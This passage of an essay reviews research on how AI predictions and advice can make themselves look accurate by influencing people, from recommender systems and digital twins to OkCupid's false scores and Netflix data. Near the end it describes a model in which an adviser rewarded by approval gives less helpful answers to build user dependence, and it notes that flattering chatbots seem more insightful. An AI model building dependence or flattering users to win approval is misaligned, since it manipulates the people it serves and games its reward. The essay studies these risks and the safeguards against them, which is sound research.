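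Perdomo then shows that these forecasts can be useless. In one example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. That forecaster has a squared error of about 0.25, as bad as any forecast can do here. A forecaster who says 0 or 1 makes the event almost impossible or almost certain, and has a squared error of only 0.01.

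The well-calibrated forecaster gives no useful information, and the one with a tiny error has made the event predictable by forecasting it, so neither has discovered anything about the world. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might think the forecaster was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Hardt considers outcomes that depend partly on the model's forecast and partly on something the model does not affect. For example, people may watch a video longer both because it is good and because the platform expected them to and displayed it prominently. Hardt proves that if developers penalize large predictions enough, repeated retraining leads to predictions proportional to the videos' quality, even when the platform affects watch time much more than quality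 does. The model may be wrong about how long people will watch, but it will rank the videos correctly. If quality made no difference, the predictions would shrink toward zero, so an adviser whose forecasts were the only influence on outcomes would gradually stop recommending anything.

Developers could estimate how strong the influence is by comparing three successive versions of the model. But these results assume that influence is proportional to the forecast and equally strong for every video. If it is stronger for some videos, the final ranking can be wrong.

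They also assume that what people want stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system in which users pick favorites from a model's output, developers retrain the model on those picks, and users' tastes drift toward what the model produces. If the picks are the only training data, any option with a large enough head start eventually takes over, and users' tastes come to match it. Users would be equally satisfied whichever option won, so their satisfaction would not show what they originally liked. If developers add enough outside data in every round, the system ends in the same state whatever its starting point.

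This is a mathematical model, but Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, describe how the same thing could happen to an individual. If a streaming service wrongly decides that a viewer likes only science fiction and recommends nothing else, the viewer will probably watch more science fiction and seem to confirm the mistake. Ontañón and Zhu faced a related problem with a fitness app that showed users other people's daily step counts. They wanted to measure whether users preferred to compare themselves with more active or less active people, so they left out features, such as competition, that might have changed that preference. They acknowledge that this may have made the app less motivating.

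### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides the clearest experimental example of predictions becoming more accurate without any knowledge of the person. Participants played a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory, in which they could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

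In an experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up a sure gain by taking only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random process had filled the box. No AI had actually made predictions about them. Human predictors also had this effect in similar imaginary situations, such as whether to attend a second job interview. People gave up the sure gain in 11% of these cases with no predictor, 27% with an AI predictor and 37% with a human expert.

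Another 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The supposed AI always predicted "only Box B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the rise came from people the system always expected to take both boxes, so Box B was always empty for them. Anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. By the last round, 69% of this group were taking both boxes, perhaps because they had learned that it paid more, not because they felt bound by the prediction.

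I don't think this explanation makes the example less relevant, because the prediction had determined where the money was. The bank's forecast works the same way, by changing the borrower's interest rate rather than their beliefs. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the system was learning about its users.

Some participants in the earlier experiment said they had tried to do the opposite of what they thought the AI expected. If enough people react like this, a visible prediction will be less accurate than the same prediction kept secret.

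### Ratings, past choices and self-forecasts

Displaying a prediction can influence the judgment later used to test it. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked members of MovieLens to rate films again while the site displayed predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. Members' new ratings moved toward the displayed numbers. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect in 2013 among people who had just watched a television program, so the effect is not limited to people who have forgotten what they thought.

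A recommender can appear much more accurate if people shift their ratings slightly toward its predictions. Suppose people move their ratings 30% of the way from their own opinion to the displayed prediction. Every error shrinks by 30%, and the average squared error falls by 51%, because 0.7² is 0.49. A website that displays its predictions beside the rating buttons could get this improvement without making better predictions.

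Follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended choices they had not made, suggest that preferences can change. So when people change their rating of a film, their opinion of it may have changed too. In 2014, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces a second time. People were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had earlier presented it as their choice. They also rated these faces as more attractive when shown them individually.

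Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect on political attitudes in 2018. They secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. When participants answered the questions again a week later, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants asked to argue for the positions they supposedly held. If a digital twin gives its owner a wrong account of their opinion and prompts them to explain it, their opinion could change in the same way, and the twin's answer would then count as correct when checked against a later survey.

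People's own forecasts can have this effect too. In a small experiment before the 1984 US presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked some students to predict whether they would vote. About 87% of them voted, compared with about 62% of the students who weren't asked. A later experiment in a New England town found no significant effect, so the original result probably overstated the effect. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of such questions across many kinds of behavior and found a small average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

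### Future selves and hidden arguments

A model can influence a major decision by presenting a forecast as if it were a memory. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. Some then spoke with a simulation of themselves 30 years older, which had their face, aged, and a copy of their voice. The simulation described how its life had gone since choosing one of the options.

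According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More Vivid and Useful*, 15% to 18% of people who met one future self moved toward that self's option, compared with about 8% of people who only imagined their future. When people met a future self for each option, 34% changed their minds, compared with 11% of the control group. Others also met a third self who had taken a path the system had invented, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering instead of a doctor or an engineer. Of these, 20% chose the new path, compared with 2.7% of the control group.

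Each of the five groups had only about 38 people, so 20% is about eight people and 2.7% is one. The study also measured which option people favored right after the conversation, not what they later did. It is unclear how hard the simulations pushed people toward an option. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers kept the simulations from making suggestions, but the paper describes a single future self as "advocating" for its option.

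Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these "simulations, not prophecies", because they were not based on any information about how either life would turn out. If someone chose law school after hearing a contented older self describe it, and was contented 30 years later, the simulation would look like an accurate prediction. An equally contented simulation of a doctor might have looked just as accurate if the person had chosen medicine.

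However, a chatbot's influence is not always large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, it moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect did not clearly grow over time. A single open conversation about the policy moved people's views about ten times as much.

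This is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot people use regularly will reshape their opinions. It is less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks which job to take gets an explicit recommendation on the question they care about, which is more like the open conversation than the hidden arguments.

Waiting before asking for a verdict may not remove the advice's influence either. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI could not make people more confident in what they already believed, so agreeing with users may affect their later verdicts less than arguing with them.

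### The Forer effect

People may also feel that a model knows them before it has predicted anything. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then handed each of them a description supposedly based on their own answers. Every student received the same text, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book. The description included, for example, statements that they needed other people to like them and were sometimes unsure whether they had made the right decision. The students rated its accuracy at 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

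Most of the statements probably were true of the students. Their mistake was to treat the description as specific to them when it would have fitted almost anyone. This is the base-rate problem again, with the person described as the judge. Someone reading a model's description of them can't easily notice the problem, because they don't see what the model would have written about others.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, found something similar with predictions attributed to AI. After a simulated investment game, 238 people received made-up predictions about their future investing, which they believed came from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. The researchers estimated that people would typically rate the validity of a favorable AI prediction at 5.1 out of 7. People rated the predictions' personalization even higher. The AI predictions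 seemed about as valid to them as those from the personality test and somewhat more valid than those from astrology. People who believed the astrological predictions were also more likely to believe the AI ones.

Whether a prediction was flattering affected its ratings more than its supposed source did. The researchers randomly assigned people favorable or unfavorable predictions, and those who received unfavorable ones rated their validity 1.2 points lower. A chatbot that describes its users favorably may therefore seem to understand them better than one that is accurate.

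Someone's sense that a model knows them is weak evidence that it does. Suppose 90% of people accept a description based on their own data and 80% accept a generic one. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the description is personal by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the two kinds of description were equally likely beforehand, the probability that an accepted description is personal rises from 50% to 53%.

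People may not even need a description. In Naito and Shirado's experiment with 601 people, those who had only read that an AI would predict their choice expected it to be right 62% of the time. Others first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make them feel "Understood" and to end by saying it knew what they would do next. This group expected the prediction to be right 63% of the time, so the conversation added almost nothing to the confidence people had without it, in a system they knew nothing about.

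## Experiments that separate knowing from influencing

Researchers can separate what a model knows about a person from how it influences them by changing who hears the advice, who chose it, or how they ask for a verdict on it. Each change rules out some explanations for the person's approval but not others.

### Changing the advice or the verdict

A prediction that stays sealed until the person gives their verdict can't influence that verdict. But the model may still be right only because it knows what most people like. The test also covers only what happens when people get no advice.

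A group that gets no advice shows how many people would have been satisfied anyway. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice. In a control group that chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, so the effect of asking for personal advice was about 16 percentage points. This difference still combines the effects of knowledge and influence, because the people who got advice were exposed to both. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, perhaps because the advice suited people better or because it was more persuasive.

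Researchers can isolate a model's influence by giving people randomly chosen advice and presenting it as the model's own. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then randomly showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Neither recommendation depended on who received it. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation had put 20 percentage points more into risky funds, the final portfolios would have differed by about 7 points in their share of risky funds. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the researchers detected no difference in return relative to risk.

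People follow random advice even when they know it is random. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) analyzed 22,511 coin tosses from an experiment with people who were undecided about a choice. Two months later, about 63% of those who replied to a survey had followed the coin. The share was 56% for important questions such as whether to leave a job. If the tosses had been scored as predictions, they would have been right about 63% of the time. The true effect was probably smaller, because people who followed the coin may have been more likely to reply.

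Researchers could also give people advice from someone else's digital twin. This repeats the swap test, except that the person hears the advice. The advice still has the twin's confident manner and draws on its knowledge of people in general, but it isn't tailored to the person hearing it. People will notice if the twin mentions a sister they don't have, so researchers would have to remove such details from everyone's advice, which may also remove some of what makes a real twin persuasive.

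How a model talks to people can affect them even when it knows nothing about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The model had a summary of a survey each person had completed in the first group, summaries of their earlier conversations in the second, and no personal information in the third. After the first conversation, people in the first two groups were less willing to act on the advice than people in the third. The second group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on that day and differed from the third group's only in being instructed to personalize its answers, so knowledge of the person can't explain the difference between those two groups.

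By the end of the study, people found the personalized models much more personal than the others, but no more useful or competent. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in every group. A company that tested only its personalized model could easily have concluded, wrongly, that these ratings rose because the model was learning about its users.

Delaying the verdict gives enthusiasm time to fade, but it doesn't undo what people did because of the advice. After a year in a new city, someone has new friends and a new routine, regardless of who suggested the move. A delay can also reveal effects that an early survey misses. In Levitt's study, making an important change had no clear effect on happiness after two months but a large positive one after six. However, people drop out over time, and Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six.

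Finally, researchers could ask people whether they approve of the advice after they have heard the best case against it. Approval that depended on hearing only one side should then weaken. But a good case against the advice might also talk someone out of a choice that suited them, so people who received random advice should hear the case against theirs too. If approval falls less for the model's picks than for random ones, that is some evidence that the model's picks suited people better.

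### Combining the changes in one experiment

Suppose researchers give each volunteer a novel and later ask whether they are glad they read it. The model picks the novel for half the volunteers, and a computer picks one at random for the rest. Within each half, researchers tell some volunteers that the book was picked by a model that knows them, and tell the others nothing about how it was picked. The table uses invented numbers.

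| Novel | Not told | Told the model picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% glad | 72% glad |
| Model's pick | 60% glad | 80% glad |

When the model picks a book and readers are told so, 80% approve, which is the naive score. Among people who were told nothing, approval was 10 points higher for the model's picks than for random ones, which measures the model's knowledge. Among people who got a random book, believing that the model had picked it raised approval by 22 points, which measures its influence. The model's influence therefore raised approval more than twice as much as its knowledge did.

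Knowledge and influence add up to 32 points, but the naive score is only 30 points above the 50% for a random, unlabeled book. The effects overlap slightly, perhaps because the label can't change the answer of a reader who would have loved the book anyway. Among people who were told the model had picked the book, knowledge adds only 8 points (80 − 72). Researchers should therefore say which groups they are comparing.

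If there were only two novels, a random choice would match the model's pick half the time. Among people told nothing, 60% would like the model's pick and 40% would like the other book, so 50% would like a randomly chosen one. Giving people the model's pick instead of the other book would therefore raise the share who like their book by 20 points, although the comparison with a random book shows only 10.

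A small study could easily detect the influence but miss the knowledge. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 22-point difference from influence at the usual significance level, researchers need about 75 people in each of the two groups they compare. They need about 385 per group to detect the 10-point difference from knowledge.

The 10 points may also reflect general knowledge of what people like, since a model can do better than chance by giving everyone a popular novel. Another group could receive books the model had picked for someone else, again without being told. If 57% of them were glad, only 3 of the 10 points would reflect knowledge of the individual.

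None of these groups shows whether the model knows readers better than they know themselves. To test that, volunteers would have to rank the novels beforehand, and some would receive their own first choice. If 65% of that group were glad, they would have chosen better for themselves than the model did. However, people may like a book more because they remember choosing it. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a long list and waiting a few weeks before handing out the books.

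The way an option is presented can influence people even when they aren't told who chose it, as with the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), people chose films, books and podcasts from lists ordered randomly, by ChatGPT, or by a personalized ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were, but it could still have affected which items they chose.

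### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid once ran an experiment much like this one. Its match score is based on how well each person's answers to a set of questions fit what the other says they want. Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, explained in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the company wondered whether the score worked only because people believed it. It therefore told some pairs who scored 30% that they were a 90% match, and some who scored 90% that they were a 30% match.

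The table shows how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. The figures for the poor matches come from Malysz's *OKCupid* (2016), the 16% from Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014), and the 20% from Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*.

| Real score | Shown 30% | Shown 90% |
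|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

When the site works normally, people see their real scores, and good matches have conversations twice as often as poor ones, 20% against 10%. In the experiment, among pairs shown the same score, good matches had conversations more often than poor ones by 6 points if they saw 30% and by 3 points if they saw 90%. Showing a higher score raised the rate by 7 points for poor matches and 4 points for good ones. The formula's ability to identify good matches therefore accounts for between 3 and 6 points of the ten-point difference, and the displayed score accounts for the rest.

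Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". The figures of 17% and 16% fit that, but a reader responding to Wade (2014), *Does homogamy matter*, pointed out that OkCupid did not publish enough data to show how precise they are. Another reader objected that four messages are a very low bar compared with going on a date and enjoying it. A third said people trusted the score because, in their experience, it was usually right. If so, some of the score's influence came from its past accuracy, and users might have stopped believing it if the site had always displayed random numbers.

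This experiment also differs from the one with novels because everyone saw a score. A 30% match is a warning, so the table compares encouragement with discouragement and can't show what people would have done with no score. The table also leaves out the score's effect on whether people wrote a first message. According to Malysz, poor matches sent one 14.2% of the time when shown 30% and 16.9% of the time when shown 90%. Multiplying these figures by the rates in the table shows that the false 90% score roughly doubled the chance of a conversation, from about 1.4% to 2.9%.

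OkCupid told users their correct scores after the experiment, but many were angry. The announcement came weeks after news that Facebook had altered the feeds of more than 600,000 people to study their emotions, as Mangalindan (2014) recalled in *OKCupid*. Dalton (2014) defended the site in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* and argued that experiments on users were common. But a commenter on Rudder's post who had run psychology experiments distinguished testing versions of a website from lying to its users, and recommended independent review. Another commenter said they had turned people down because of their scores.

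The second complaint seems more serious, because someone wrongly told that they are a bad match may never meet a person they would have liked, while someone wrongly told that they are a good match may waste an evening. Researchers can avoid the deception by telling volunteers in advance that some advice will be random, as in a drug trial with a placebo. This would probably weaken the influence they want to measure, but Levitt's participants knew they were following a coin, and it still affected what they did.

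### Knowing whom a recommendation will move

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a Netflix study, examines a similar question on a much larger scale, using data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. It compares how likely people were to watch a title when Netflix recommended it to them with how likely an average user would be to watch it without a recommendation, then divides the difference into three parts.

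| Part of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The people who got the recommendation were likelier to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
| A recommendation makes even an average user likelier to watch | 6.8% |
| The recommendation had a larger effect on the people who got it than it would on an average user | 41.9% |

In the experiment with novels, the first part would be knowledge and the second influence. The third part is the extra effect of combining them, which was slightly negative for the novels but is large at Netflix. Netflix's system seems good at identifying people whom a recommendation will affect.

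That could be very helpful, because a viewer may love a film they had never heard of, and the system can only help them find it by influencing what they watch. But a system that had learned which viewers are easily influenced would produce the same pattern. The study can't distinguish these cases because it measured what people watched, not whether they were glad they had. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, avoid precise claims about the value to users.

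They estimate that recommending titles at random would reduce viewing by 16%, and that recommending popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Most of the benefit over random recommendations therefore comes from personalization, whereas most of the accuracy of the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies came from general knowledge. These estimates depend on a statistical model of viewers' choices, but the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated well with the results of a randomized experiment (0.86).

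*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports another randomized experiment at Netflix that also measured viewing as its outcome. Better recommendations increased plays per visit by 0.47%.

### Limiting an adviser's influence from outside

An experiment measures influence at one point in time, but people may come to rely on an adviser more as they use it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines mathematically whether any safeguard can limit the harm an adviser does when its messages can increase that reliance.

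In Oberman's model, a person does what the adviser says with probability ε in each round, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the latest message builds it. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance because people who already defer to an adviser question it less. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which leaves η at zero, or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. The second kind costs some approval now and earns more in every later round.

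Whether the adviser gains from building dependence depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's example, building dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from zero to 0.01. Each later round brings an extra 0.01 of approval, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. The extra approval is worth 0.097 over 15 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, but 0.102 over 16 rounds, which makes building dependence the better strategy. If nothing ever resets the relationship and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser will build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows it about 47% of the time.

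Oberman proves a different result for each of three safeguards. The weakest safeguard checks at launch that no message can change the person's behavior by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes this check automatically, even while reliance grows, so passing guarantees nothing about later harm.

A cap on reliance, enforced from outside whatever happens in the conversation, does limit the harm. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before, the cap reduces what they can be sure of achieving by at most

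cap / (1 − γ)².

When γ is 0.95, the most anyone could achieve is 20. A cap of 2% limits the loss to 8, but a cap of 5% allows a loss of the full 20 and so gives no protection. The guarantee is useful only when the cap is very tight or the person's horizon is short.

The remaining safeguard is to erase the relationship regularly. If the resets are frequent enough, such as every 15 rounds in the example, the adviser never benefits from building dependence. A persuasive adviser could still gain a lot of influence within a single session. Neither resets nor a cap can reverse the effects of advice a person has already followed.

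The proofs require that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do on their own, which is realistic for a chatbot. They also require that people who don't follow the advice act as if they had not heard it, but someone told to take a detour might guess that there is traffic and find their own route. Oberman leaves out the possibility that people get worse at deciding for themselves through lack of practice. He also notes that the people enforcing a cap may themselves rely on AI.

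For later verdicts, Oberman's most important assumption is that what the person wants stays the same. The cap limits how often an adviser controls someone's actions, but not how much the adviser changes their tastes, and changing their tastes can lead them to approve of the advice. It also isn't obvious how to enforce a cap without measuring reliance. One way to measure it would be to occasionally replace a few harmless recommendations with random ones, with the user's consent, and see how often the user follows the random ones.

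### What these experiments cannot reach

Some of a model's judgments about a person can be tested only if the person hears them. Suppose a model correctly judges that a shy student would enjoy teaching, but the student will apply for a teaching job only if someone encourages them. If researchers kept the prediction from the student, the student would not apply and the prediction would never be tested. Researchers could instead give some students advice the model wrote for them, and give others advice it wrote for a similar student. If the first group were more satisfied with their careers, the model's knowledge of each student would have helped, even though it helped only by influencing them.

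Researchers can't randomly assign people to marry, divorce or have children. Levitt adds that forcing random couples to divorce would not be informative, because the useful question is whether divorce is right for people who are seriously considering it. The coin-toss study solved this by recruiting undecided people, so its results may not apply to anyone else. It may also be harder to test a model's knowledge of these people if they are undecided because their options are about equally good.

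Even undecided people usually make important choices for themselves. On important questions, people in Levitt's study followed the coin toss 56% of the time, so those told to make a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make it than those told not to. If a model's advice shifted choices by the same amount, and following the model's pick made people 10 points more likely to endorse their choice, then people advised to follow the pick would be only about 1.2 points more likely to endorse their choice than people advised against it. Detecting that difference would take more than 25,000 people in each group, which is more than the total number of coin tosses in Levitt's study.

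A person who has used a model for years also has no baseline free of its influence. If a streaming service has led someone to like science fiction, a sealed prediction that they will enjoy the next science fiction film will probably be right. Sealing the prediction prevents only that prediction from influencing them. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, five days were enough to change some attitudes. People whose model had no personal information, or only a memory of earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice.

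A break from the model might reduce its influence, but it would not restore the tastes and habits the person had before. Researchers would do better to recruit people who are about to start using a model and randomly assign some of them to wait. That is becoming difficult, since Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. Even people who agreed to wait for one model would probably get advice from another.
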